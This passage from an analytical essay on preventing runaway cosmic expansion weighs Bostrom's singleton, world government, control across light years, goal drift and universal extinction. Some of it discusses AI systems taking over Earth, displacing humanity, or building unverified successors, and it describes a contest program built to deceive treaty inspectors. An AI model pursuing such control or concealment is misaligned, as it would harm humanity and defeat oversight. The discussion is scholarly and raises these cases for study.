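To keep the aims of agents at the frontier from changing, somebody needs power over everyone who might set off for it. Bostrom would give that power to one authority with no superior and no equal. His proposal is the most direct answer to the selection argument, which assumes that nobody stops the agents that put the most resources into expansion, because such an authority could stop them.

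### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Because it allocates territory, it can abolish the first-come, first-served rule that lets expanders win.

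A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. A singleton that lets an expedition found an independent colony therefore stops being a singleton. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once, but only if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom allows a singleton to take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if nobody could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving the inhabitants to run everything else. Any of these singletons could stop a launch if it actually controlled the launchers and the energy.

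Bostrom's more abstract cases are less convincing as protection against expanders. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, he would count those values and everyone who holds them as an agency in a broad sense. But agreement alone gives nobody the means to stop a later dissenter, and a handful of dissenters is enough to start an expansion.

He also imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check on one another, everyone else gains by joining, so it may spread to the whole society. But a locust bound for an empty galaxy wants nothing from the followers, so it has no such reason to join, and someone would still have to be able to stop its ship.

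### Why Bostrom thinks nothing smaller would do

In his 2004 paper on how competition could eliminate love, play and conversation, Bostrom considers two ways to protect the eudaemonic agents who still care about such things. He rejects the first, which is to prevent their ruthless competitors from arising. The second is to change which traits society rewards. Laws, taxes and customs already help determine who prospers and multiplies, so a society could design them to favour eudaemonic agents.

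A crude way to do this would be to ban minds from outsourcing their thinking to specialists. That would sacrifice a lot of output, because outsourcing is often the most productive way to get something done. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the largest gains. He would perhaps also ban the creation of the most dangerous types of agent. Other agents without eudaemonic interests could stay, since many would be harmless or even useful.

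Bostrom argues that eudaemonic minds would need subsidies even though people already value them, partly because their survival is a public good. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution will hardly affect the outcome, so each spends the money on something else and the minds die out.

A single country could adopt the taxes and subsidies, but its economy would grow more slowly. Suppose two countries start with equal wealth, and one grows at 5% a year while the other, because of its policy, grows at 4%. After a century the second country has 28% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries less than 1%. The policy suppresses selection among the country's own citizens, but selection among countries then works against the country itself. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy long before the country fell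 behind. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could keep the policy without being outcompeted.

Bostrom adds that even a general war might end in a singleton. If advanced agents can commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents could negotiate a place in the winning coalition, and the other winners could not break the agreement. He regards this as a destructive and risky way to reach a regime that people could create without the war.

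The argument assumes that competition would have terrible results, which Bostrom says we don't know. It also assumes that a country that falls behind will eventually lose what it has. A poorer power that could defend its stars might keep both the stars and its policy, although it would still tend to lose the race for unclaimed galaxies.

### Other ways to stop competition from deciding

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming.

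Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent such a future. They are a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, and a defensive advantage large enough for each power to ignore its competitors. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

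Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of failing to appear must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To lower that minimum to 1%, they would need to be about 78% confident that each of the three will appear. Assadi gives no estimate of his own and wants only to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. The true figure could be well above the minimum, since a world government might exist but fail to control competition.

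His case for expecting a world government begins with the growth of human organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states and nation states, a trend that Bostrom also relies on. A single state would be the next step. Elites might hand over power voluntarily, and countries already regulate some matters, such as human cloning, in similar ways. A new ideology might also bring about a world government. Someone in the year 600 who asked which existing empire would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

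A singleton could also arise through conquest. Assadi says the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A comparable acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%, especially if self-improving AI drives the growth. Long stagnation among a country's rivals could have the same effect. A country might even conquer the others with little economic advantage if it alone learned to block nuclear missiles.

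Assadi counters that no state has ever ruled the whole world and that many powers have always competed. Several countries might speed up together, leaving the balance of power unchanged. Greater wealth also does little to help a country conquer a weaker one that has nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence. Even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a small part of the time that remains.

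People have sometimes coordinated successfully without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places, drew lots for the places, and moved along one place each day. They policed the system themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, although no world state could force them to.

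Assadi thinks technology could make such agreements easier. Some bargains fail because each side hides how strong or determined it is, and better lie detection or cryptography might let a government prove the relevant facts without revealing other secrets. Other bargains fail because neither side can commit to keeping them. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by dividing the territory 60 to 40, but the stronger country might later use its share to demand more. To prevent this, each side could leave a large deposit that it forfeits if it cheats, or the two could jointly build machines that enforce the treaty.

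A 2015 programming contest shows why the joint machine would be hard to verify. Contestants wrote software for checking compliance with a nuclear disarmament treaty, and the code had to look honest to expert readers but cheat when run. The winning program changed how much data it compared, so an object with very little fissile material passed as a genuine warhead. A country could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Powers that wanted to inspect each other's probes for forbidden aims would face a similar task with far more complicated software.

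Some people expect advanced AI systems to solve this by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if these systems are much larger versions of present machine learning systems, they may learn little more about one another from their code than we learn about each other from brain scans. He also considers whether people's values will converge, which would leave them less to disagree about. That could happen if most moral disputes rest on factual errors, or if careful reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions. Either would help more with utilitarians and settlers than with locusts.

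The line between his first two conditions is blurred. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Bostrom's self-enforcing code is a similar borderline case. For restraining expanders, what an arrangement is called matters less than whether anyone can stop a member that has changed its mind.

### Getting there before the ships leave

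A singleton that forms after the first ships leave has to catch them. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes three chances for one actor to take control. The first is on Earth, by having the most powerful AI or mastering self-replicating machines. The second is in the solar system, by building a swarm of energy collectors around the Sun, and the third is in the galaxy, by settling it first. According to the post, reaching the third stage with the competition still open would be a failure, because it would likely lead to conflict, waste and disasters that spread between stars.

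Collectors help build more collectors, so an early start on the swarm gives a large advantage. In the post's model, the first mover has about 80 times its initial collector area after four years. If it began with $500 million, a rival who noticed only at that point would have to invest $40 billion to catch up.

Commenters doubted that the gap would be so large. One argued that every faction with the necessary technology would know the stakes and start at once. Another thought that growth on Earth might settle the matter before anybody built much in space.

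The post raises these possibilities to warn against them. A head start large enough for a well-meaning authority to establish itself would be just as useful to a company or government that only wanted to rule. The race to become the singleton could also be as wasteful as the race for galaxies that the singleton is meant to prevent.

### Governing across light years

Suppose a singleton has formed and controls the whole solar system. Signals between the planets take minutes or hours, and force is easy to apply at short range. *Planetary Unity and Galactic Empires*, an essay on science fiction, points out that attacking down into a planet's gravity well is much easier than attacking up out of it, so a dominant fleet could rule a varied group of planets as Athens ruled its city-states.

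Other stars would be harder to govern because messages would take years to arrive. When a letter from London to Calcutta took around half a year by sail, governors had to use their own judgement in the meantime. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* gives an older case, in which runners carried news of the new moon out from Jerusalem and distant communities made do with an approximate date. An empire that could tolerate a year's delay instead of three months still couldn't govern another star, because a message travels at most one light year in that time and the nearest star is more than four light years away.

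*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) sets a larger limit of one "light-lifetime", the distance light travels in a lifetime. Beyond that, it argues, colonies become separate cultures that no conqueror could control. For humans, this means a radius of about 80 light years in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. But the limit depends on how quickly the colonists change. Machines that kept the same character for a million years could act as one culture across the whole galaxy, even if every exchange of messages took 100,000 years.

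*Against the Empire* (2008) says that Chinese civilisation and the Roman Catholic Church have survived so long because they understood the limits of resources and communication, and that disregard for those limits contributed to the fall of every historical empire. It concedes that human history is its weakest evidence.

If settlement spreads across many galaxies, home cannot supervise most of the territory. Suppose settlers advance from home at a constant fraction *f* of light speed until cosmic expansion stops them. By Ord's geometry, news of a colony's founding can reach home from a share 1/(1 + *f*)³ of the volume they eventually settle, and a reply from home can reach a share 1/(1 + 2*f*)³.

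| Speed of settlement (share of light speed) | Share of settled volume that can report its founding | Share that can receive a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 58% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 80% | 17% | 6% |
| 99% | 13% | 4% |

A slow expansion is therefore much easier to govern, but it gives up nearly all of the galaxies and leaves them to any faster expedition that slips away. Even where a reply can arrive, it may take billions of years. Forethought adds that someone has to want to act on the news. Punishing a distant aggressor would be difficult and take a lot of resources, and the inhabitants of nearby galaxies might prefer to stay out of it and strengthen their own defences.

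Bostrom addressed this difficulty in a 2004 footnote. The singleton would give every colonist it sends out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require colonists to give their offspring the same desire. Another would require stricter checks as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero. The singleton could also postpone settlement until it knew how to do all this.

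The rule about rising standards matters most because it keeps the expected number of defections finite. A wave of settlement moving at constant speed creates settlements in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. If the risk per settlement falls by a steady percentage, that decline eventually outpaces the growth in settlements. For most of those billions of years, though, there may be no new technology with which to raise the standard. Colonists would then have to keep lowering the risk by other means, such as adding more independent checks, even in places from which no report can ever reach home.

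Waiting loses little by comparison, since even a million years of preparation would put very few galaxies out of reach. The singleton only has to prevent anyone else from leaving in the meantime.

### Why a central power might forbid colonies

Hanson doubts that a central government would risk settling other stars. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he supposes that within a few centuries a strong world government is managing economic competition, population growth and drift in people's values. Independent colonies could undo that control by letting their populations explode, changing their values and building industries that outcompete those at home. Their independence would also lower the status of whoever runs the central government.

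The authorities would then want to keep the colonies under tight control, which Hanson thinks would be very hard. Distant colonists cannot wait for approval of every decision, and they cannot take part in government as equals without greatly slowing it. A single lasting escape would also undo every success elsewhere, and the danger grows as the colonies multiply and spread. A commenter on the essay considered sending a governor and a garrison to each system, but saw little reason for the garrison to keep obeying when replacements and supplies would take generations to arrive. The simplest policy is to ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable distance.

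Bostrom wants a singleton partly so that settlement can proceed without a wasteful race. Hanson expects the same authority to prevent settlement altogether, which would prevent the waste but leave the galaxies uninhabited.

A ban would improve the odds of stopping defectors. On the earlier model of independent settlements, a single solar system needs a failure rate of one in ten billion per century to have a 99% chance of producing no launch in ten billion years. Each of a million settlements would need a rate a million times lower for the same overall chance. But the solar system's rate has to cover every faction in it, including any that controls even a millionth of the Sun's output. Another of Hanson's commenters pointed out that people still escape from North Korea, and asked what sort of tyranny could reduce the number to zero for ever.

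So the authority would need continuous control over large energy supplies and anything that could serve as a launcher. That is less intrusive than watching every thought and conversation, but the watchers would still have to stay loyal for longer than the Earth has existed.

### Whether its aims would hold

Human governments have trouble keeping the same aims for even one generation. When the emperor Marcus Aurelius died in 180 AD, his son Commodus succeeded him and showed much more interest in gladiator fights than in governing Rome. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* pairs this story with a parable about the founder of a social movement, who lets new leaders take it over and publicly endorses views she privately rejects. Within ten years, the movement is doing more harm than the problem it set out to solve.

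Minds that run on computers might avoid the problem of succession. In a 2010 paper on emulated brains, Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copied minds whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. An official willing to be shut down for the good of the group has little reason to seize power, and a government could staff its police with copies of one trusted person. Shulman recognised that such groups might solve global coordination problems but also override human values.

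*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, 2022), on which Assadi draws, argues similarly that control could last. Writing is currently the best way to pass values on, but it loses information each time somebody puts an idea into words. A machine that can do almost all human work could carry a complicated set of values in full, correct any errors in its memory, and respond intelligently to physical threats. It need not age or die. If its goals drifted, its makers or its own copies could restore an earlier version.

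Restoring an earlier version requires someone who can recognise the drift and still wants to reverse it. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which a mind about to alter itself first appoints trusted agents, perhaps including a copy of itself, who may undo the change if they think the earlier self would have disapproved. This works well for sudden changes, but a slow drift that also affected the overseers would go unnoticed unless some of them stayed unchanged. Those overseers might then be unable to understand what their successors have learned.

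In a 2026 online debate about singletons, one participant argued that even an authority with no equals remains under selection pressure from within, because it still has to cope with new ideas, errors, rebellious descendants and the physics of very long distances. If it stops becoming more intelligent and capable, the participant said, it decays and its parts go back to competing. The participant cited Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire as supreme authorities in their own smaller worlds, and noted that the British Empire helped produce the Industrial Revolution before it stagnated and dissolved.

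The collapse of those empires is weak evidence about an authority made of machines with no outside rivals, because each empire had foreign rivals, human officials who died, and no way to copy a loyal servant. The general point is harder to answer. Any large organisation promotes some of its parts over others. If the parts that gain budget and staff are the ones best at getting them, the organisation will slowly fill up with such parts. Bostrom accepts that a singleton must regulate its domestic affairs to stop a challenge from developing, and his taxes and subsidies are meant to do that. But the agents who would gain from lower taxes have a reason to influence whoever sets them.

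Robin Hanson raises a related worry, which Assadi mentions in passing. Legal systems, software and firms seem to rot with age, and competition removes the worst of them. A world government would have no competitor to replace it when it rots.

The authority seems most likely to remain stable if it has very little to do. An agency that only controls launches needs few officials, few changes of policy and a goal simple enough to check. An agency that sets tax rates for every kind of mind, as Bostrom's full programme requires, has to keep making judgements, and its aims could shift with each one.

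### Rivals from outside

A singleton that has solved its internal problems may still meet another civilisation. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the whole problem of competition returns whenever two civilisations from different planets meet. By Bostrom's definition, neither is still a singleton once they are within reach of each other, unless one can dominate the other.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, reports a suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation among AI systems. A singleton AI that expected competition from aliens might be under pressure to build more powerful successors quickly, before it could verify that they fully shared its goals. It would lose some of its aims at each step. This could happen without any rebellion inside the singleton, and even if no aliens ever arrived.

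The pressure depends on how much the singleton would gain by redesigning itself faster. Hanson guesses that we would meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, and on that timescale a few thousand years spent checking each successor would hardly matter. The pressure is greatest early on, when the singleton doesn't know how close its rivals are and each new design is far more capable than the last. It should fade once technology has almost stopped improving, because a risky new successor would then add little strength. A singleton that finished its most dangerous redesigns before settling anywhere would face less risk from drift, but it would be gambling that no rival was close.

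The ban on colonies has the opposite weakness. Hanson says it would put a civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one. He expects the authorities to discount this danger because it is distant and nobody has proved that such aliens exist. A singleton could keep a strong defensive force instead, but each squadron stationed far from home might defect.

### What it could cost

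If a country adopts ruinous policies, its rivals may overtake it or invade, its people may leave, and better-run countries provide examples to copy. Under a singleton, everything would depend on one authority, and Bostrom points out that none of these safeguards would work if it were bad. He suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies inside its borders, which would keep some of the examples but would not restore the outside pressure.

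The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes on world government, thinks a global tyranny would be easier to maintain than a national one. With no outside world to observe, its rulers would not see directly that a better way of life was possible. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind other countries, and they could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a singleton by how long it would last, because a tyranny that forbids all change may outlast a free society that keeps revising its laws.

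Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) warns that expansion into space could bring totalitarian government, on Earth and in the colonies. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes the danger seriously and proposes federal government as the answer. A federation would let planets run most of their own affairs and divide power among them. To restrain expanders, however, the members would have to give up control of launches, and whoever held that control could threaten all of them. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of force would make tyranny less likely, but it would also slow the response to a ship that is already leaving.

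A well-meaning singleton could lock in a mistake. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives only a 10–30% chance that humanity will work out a sound set of moral goals for a galactic civilisation. On that estimate, an authority that fixed its values now would probably fix the wrong ones and then defend them very effectively. Leaving the values open to revision avoids this but allows the drift that the authority is supposed to prevent. A singleton could perhaps fix only the rule against unauthorised expansion and leave the rest open, but even that rule may be mistaken.

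Bostrom notes that trying to impose a singleton by force would be dangerous in a world where its opponents have significant power, and that trying to prevent one might be dangerous too. Some forms of singleton would add layers of bureaucracy whose expense could exceed the gains from coordination.

The definition of a singleton doesn't require it to be content with what it has. A paperclip maximiser that took over the Earth would be both a singleton and an expander. Tomasik points out more generally that a single AI in control may pursue a goal that humans find pointless. A more benign authority might also expand, to create good lives or to reach the galaxies before somebody worse does. The 990 contented civilisations might be unable to distinguish such an authority from the ten expanders.

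Such a singleton would at least have no competitor at home to race against, so it would have less reason to burn galaxies for speed. The fuel saved may be of great value if the singleton has humane aims, but a paperclip maximiser would only use it to make more paperclips.

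## Universal extinction

Universal extinction is the end of all agents capable of expanding, everywhere in the region concerned. A pessimist could conclude that only an empty universe is safe, because an authority strong enough to stop every expander might itself turn out to be one. Extinction would keep expanders from dominating, but it would also destroy the 990 contented civilisations that a remedy is supposed to protect. Philosophers have mostly discussed such ideas as an objection to moral theories that seem to require them.

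### What would have to die out

People often use "extinction" to mean only the end of humanity. Whether extinction would keep expanders from dominating the reachable universe depends on whether it extends beyond humanity.

| Who disappears | Who could still expand |
|---|---|
| Humanity | Machines that humans built, a later species on Earth, aliens |
| All agents that originated on Earth, including machines | A later species on Earth, aliens |
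| All possible expanders in the light cone, present and future | Nobody |

Only the last of these removes the problem, and it requires that no new expander ever arises.

Even then, it isn't obvious why anyone would prefer it. Give an empty universe a value of zero. If locusts burn every galaxy and leave nothing behind, the result is also worth about zero, so extinction would guarantee the loss it was meant to prevent. For extinction to be the better outcome, a universe dominated by expanders has to be worse than an empty one, and by enough to outweigh the chance that things go well. Let *p* be the probability that expanders dominate, *D* the value of the universe if they do, and *V* its value if they don't. Extinction is preferable only if

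*pD* + (1 − *p*)*V* < 0

If *V* is 100 and *p* is 90%, *D* has to be below about −11.

Suffering could make a dominated universe that bad. Tomasik argues that even a paperclip maximiser would probably cause a lot of it. An intelligent one would want to do science, which might include experiments on sentient creatures, and it would need large numbers of robots and engineers that might also be sentient. He also worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of useful programs that resemble the brain's pain systems closely enough to suffer. Ignoring happiness, he thinks there is about a 70% chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would increase total suffering. A mindless probe that only copies itself would cause none of this suffering, so the worry applies to expanders that think or that use minds as tools.

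### Von Hartmann's demand for a cosmic end

The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann recognized that ending one species would achieve nothing. His *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), excerpted at length in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, presents the world as the work of a blind will that strives for happiness and always gets more pain than pleasure. On his account, conscious minds develop so that, through reason, they can come to see one hope of happiness after another as an illusion and finally end all willing.

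Von Hartmann thought that individuals who renounced life achieved nothing, because the will that had produced them would go on producing others. He thought it would be equally futile for all of humanity to die out through sexual abstinence, because the world would return to its state just before the first human. The Unconscious, his name for the single reality behind all things, would use the next opportunity to make "a new man or a similar type", and the misery would start again.

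Von Hartmann therefore accepted only a "cosmic-universal" end, in which willing stops everywhere and the cosmos disappears with it. This required that most of the active spirit in the world be concentrated in humanity, that people be thoroughly convinced that existence is misery, and that they have good enough communications to make the decision together. He allowed that humanity might fail and that a later species, or the inhabitants of another star's planet, might have to finish the task. Until then he wanted people to devote themselves to life, since only the further growth of consciousness could bring the end closer.

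Few readers today will believe that stars would vanish if most minds stopped willing. Without that belief, von Hartmann's standard is much harder to meet, because a majority at one moment is no longer enough. Every possible expander would have to die out, including those who disagreed, and none could arise later. Rival species, which von Hartmann played down, would matter even if he was right that two highly developed ones would hardly exist at the same time. A species that appears a billion years after humanity can still settle the galaxies humanity left empty.

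### Smart's world-exploder

In the twentieth century the idea became an objection to negative utilitarianism, which in its strict form holds that the only moral aim is to minimise suffering. Karl Popper had suggested replacing "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" with the least avoidable suffering for all. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied with the example of a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so destroying the human race would reduce suffering, and the theory makes it the ruler's duty. Smart considered the act plainly wicked. He thought ordinary utilitarians could explain why by pointing to the happiness it would destroy.

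Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and Smart's "benevolent world-exploder" seems to violate both principles. Smart answered that we oppose even a benevolent tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run if the world were destroyed. Anyone who took the duty to minimise suffering seriously would have to let it override the other two principles.

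Simon Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) traces the objection to a 1955 Swedish book by Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils. The paper examines whether the objection gives people a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight and subtracts suffering from happiness. It does not defend killing anyone.

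Knutsson thinks it does not, because traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone in a paradise without suffering, where total well-being is 1,000, and replace them with beings whose total would be 1,001. Traditional utilitarianism makes the killing right if no other option produces more well-being. A utilitarian expander would be in a similar situation if it met the 990 contented civilisations and believed that their stars could support slightly more happiness with new occupants. So the theory that Smart found safer can also justify wiping out everyone in the way, and it gives the killer a reason to expand afterwards.

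One reply available to defenders of either theory is that the killing would be less objectionable than it sounds. Knutsson argues that this reply works better for negative utilitarians, since we generally find it easier to excuse killing that prevents harm, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal, than killing that makes room for extra happiness. The comparison is strained because the animal is in agony, whereas strict negative utilitarianism would also support killing the inhabitants of a near-paradise who suffer only an occasional headache.

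A more practical reply is that killing everyone is probably never the best available act. Beings that suffer could evolve again, as H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins pointed out in 1963. If only humans died, wild animals might multiply, and nobody would be left to help them. Knutsson also lists opposing considerations, such as the suffering humans might spread by settling space, and doesn't claim to know which side is stronger.

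Some utilitarians, following R. M. Hare, say that people do more good overall if they develop firm dispositions against killing than if they calculate each case afresh. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory because utilitarianism would still count killing as right in the exceptional case, regardless of what a person of good character would do.

He compares two theories, and a reader may well decide that both are wrong about killing. Some opponents of negative utilitarianism accept the comparison. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson grants that many of the usual objections have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and he looks for new ones that don't. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) instead revises the theory, replacing its measure of pleasure and pain with one based on needs to avoid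 a duty to end all sentient life.

### Who would be left to take the galaxies

Even if many civilisations somehow came to favour extinction, the ones that agreed to it would be those whose expansion there was least reason to prevent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a related point in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* about the much milder idea of letting wiser descendants decide whether to settle space at all. Descendants who would stay at home for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly humanely, while indifferent or malicious ones would go anyway.

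Extinction would make the same selection harsher, because if the 990 contented civilisations ended themselves, the ten expanders would have no opponents left. Extinction passes the first of the three tests of stability, drifting aims, because a civilisation that no longer exists can't change its aims. It fails the test of defectors unless it is complete, and even then newcomers could undo it.

If people died out because an AI with other goals displaced them, that AI would probably settle space itself, so human extinction would be an early stage of the expansion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that the AI might create large numbers of digital minds as tools without caring about their welfare.

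Earth would also have time left in which another technological species could evolve. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate that complex life has about 1.1 billion years left on Earth. Whether that is long enough depends on how hard the stages of evolution are. In their model, a hard step is one that on average takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never complete it. The chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps within time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>*n*</sup>.

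Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If life had to repeat six hard steps in the remaining time, its chance of success would be about 14,000 times smaller than over the full period, and that chance was already tiny. But if only humans were gone, most of the steps would still be complete. Whether a successor appeared would then depend on the last stretch, from clever animals to builders of rockets. A successor is likely if that stretch is easy by evolutionary standards, but probably wouldn't appear if it is a hard step.

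### The grabby aliens model

Newcomers could also arrive from elsewhere, and Hanson and colleagues built their model to estimate when. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and keeps them unless another grabby civilisation takes them. There can also be quiet civilisations, which stay small, die young or leave no visible trace.

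The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. Many stars will live far longer than the Sun. If their planets can support life, and if the chance of advanced life rises steeply with the time available, nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have evolved before that deadline.

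The model has three parameters. The first is the number of hard steps, for which the history of life on Earth suggests a middle value of about six. The second is the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, which follows from treating humanity's date as a typical starting date for one. The third is the speed at which they expand. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence poorly, because a slowly expanding civilisation would appear as an enormous patch in the sky long before it arrived, and astronomers see no such patches. A fast one would arrive soon after it became visible, so most observers who haven't yet been overrun would see nothing.

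With these inputs, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies could fit roughly 700 to 200,000 territories of that size, though the two estimates may rely on different definitions of a galaxy. Humanity's disappearance would remove one contender out of hundreds or thousands. Many of the others would already be expanding, and nothing decided on Earth could affect them in time.

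The estimates depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. If planets of small, long-lived stars are not habitable and there were fewer than three hard steps, humans are not especially early and there is much less to explain. Treating our date as typical is also a strong assumption, since humans may never become grabby. Hanson and colleagues respond by analogy that a traveller on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high a jump would go, without jumping.

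The empty sky may also be weak evidence that nobody is expanding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without leaving conspicuous traces. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which expanders make subtle changes and may spread more slowly. An empty sky therefore doesn't make extinction look safer, because unseen expanders could still take the empty galaxies. Extinction would look safer if Carlsmith is right that nobody else exists in the light cone.

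*Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* uses models of this kind to estimate how much of humanity's share others would take if humanity never used it. Its best guess is 84%, and its conservative figure is 64%. Both figures come from evidential decision theory, which counts what a choice reveals about the choices of similar agents elsewhere, so they are not ordinary probabilities. Under that theory, someone deciding here is in effect also deciding for exact copies in other parts of a vast universe. Universes where civilisations are common contain more of these copies, so they get more weight. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of the choice itself, gives more weight to universes where humanity is alone, because humanity could affect the most there. With that weighting, most of the resources would go unclaimed.

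### Tomasik's calculation

If other civilizations would settle the galaxies that humans didn't, a pessimist about human settlement has to compare the two outcomes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that this should change pessimists' views more than optimists'. Someone who expects humanity's descendants to make the universe worse should expect other civilizations to do even more harm, since humanity's descendants are more likely to share the values that humans would hold after reflection. An optimist can hope that other civilizations would also do some good.

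In an example that counts only suffering, Tomasik scores settlement by aliens at −1 and settlement guided by humane values at −0.5. If those were the only possibilities, it would be less bad for Earth to settle the galaxies whenever the chance *P* that aliens would otherwise settle them exceeded 50%.

But people who set out with humane values may lose control, either to competition or to an AI with other goals. Tomasik scores that outcome at −1, the same as alien settlement, and supposes that it happens half the time. Settlement from Earth then has an expected score of

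0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75

If Earth's agents are absent, the expected score is −*P*. Their absence is worse only if *P* exceeds 75%. More generally, if humane values lose control with probability *Q*, the threshold is (1 + *Q*)/2.

| Chance that humane values lose control | Chance of alien settlement above which Earth's absence is worse |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 75% |
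| 75% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 95% |

Tomasik finds it hard to be more than 75% confident that aliens would come, because so little is known about why the sky looks empty. The published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If they are read as the expected share of Earth's galaxies that aliens would take, 84% gives a score of −0.84, which is worse than −0.75, and 64% gives a better score of −0.64. A successor species on Earth would raise the total chance of replacement. If aliens and a successor each had an independent 50% chance of settling the galaxies, the chance that at least one would do so is 75%, exactly the threshold.

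The answer also depends on the score given to a runaway AI. Tomasik tries a version in which aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to such an AI. In that version, the threshold falls to 50% if the AI causes no suffering. If the AI scores −1, the threshold is 75% again, and if the AI is ten times as bad as the aliens, the threshold rises above 95%.

All these scores are negative because Tomasik leaves out happiness. If humane settlement scored +1 instead of −0.5, settlement from Earth would average zero, and Earth's absence would be worse if there were any chance of alien settlement. Someone who expects good lives in the galaxies can therefore accept his arithmetic but reject his conclusion.

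Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the universe may already contain suffering that humanity's descendants could relieve. Tomasik is doubtful, because life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and settlers who collected the rest could run vastly more minds. Unless very few of those minds suffered, settlement would add more suffering than a rescue mission removed.

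On Tomasik's numbers, a permanently empty universe would score zero, which is better than every alternative. But his calculation compares Earth's presence with Earth's absence, and Earth's absence would not stop others from occupying the universe. Someone would have to remain to turn newcomers away, so the extinction would not be universal.

### The one event that would bar newcomers

Stone's argument about interstellar travel involves vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would begin when a region of space dropped to a lower-energy state. The change would spread and alter the laws of physics so much that life as we know it could never exist in the affected region again.

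Vacuum decay is possible only if the present vacuum is metastable, meaning that it is long-lived but does not have the lowest possible energy. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about this and received 20 replies. The average probability given for metastability was 46%, but seven physicists answered 10% or less, six answered 50%, and seven answered 70–95%. Most agreed that the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, predicts metastability. They disagreed about whether to trust the theory at energies far beyond those tested in experiments, and several who answered 50% meant that nobody can know.

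The survey also asked whether, if the vacuum is metastable, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause it to decay. Eleven of the 20 answered 0%, many of them reasoning that it would already have happened naturally if it were possible. Five answered 90–100%, on the principle that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics allow.

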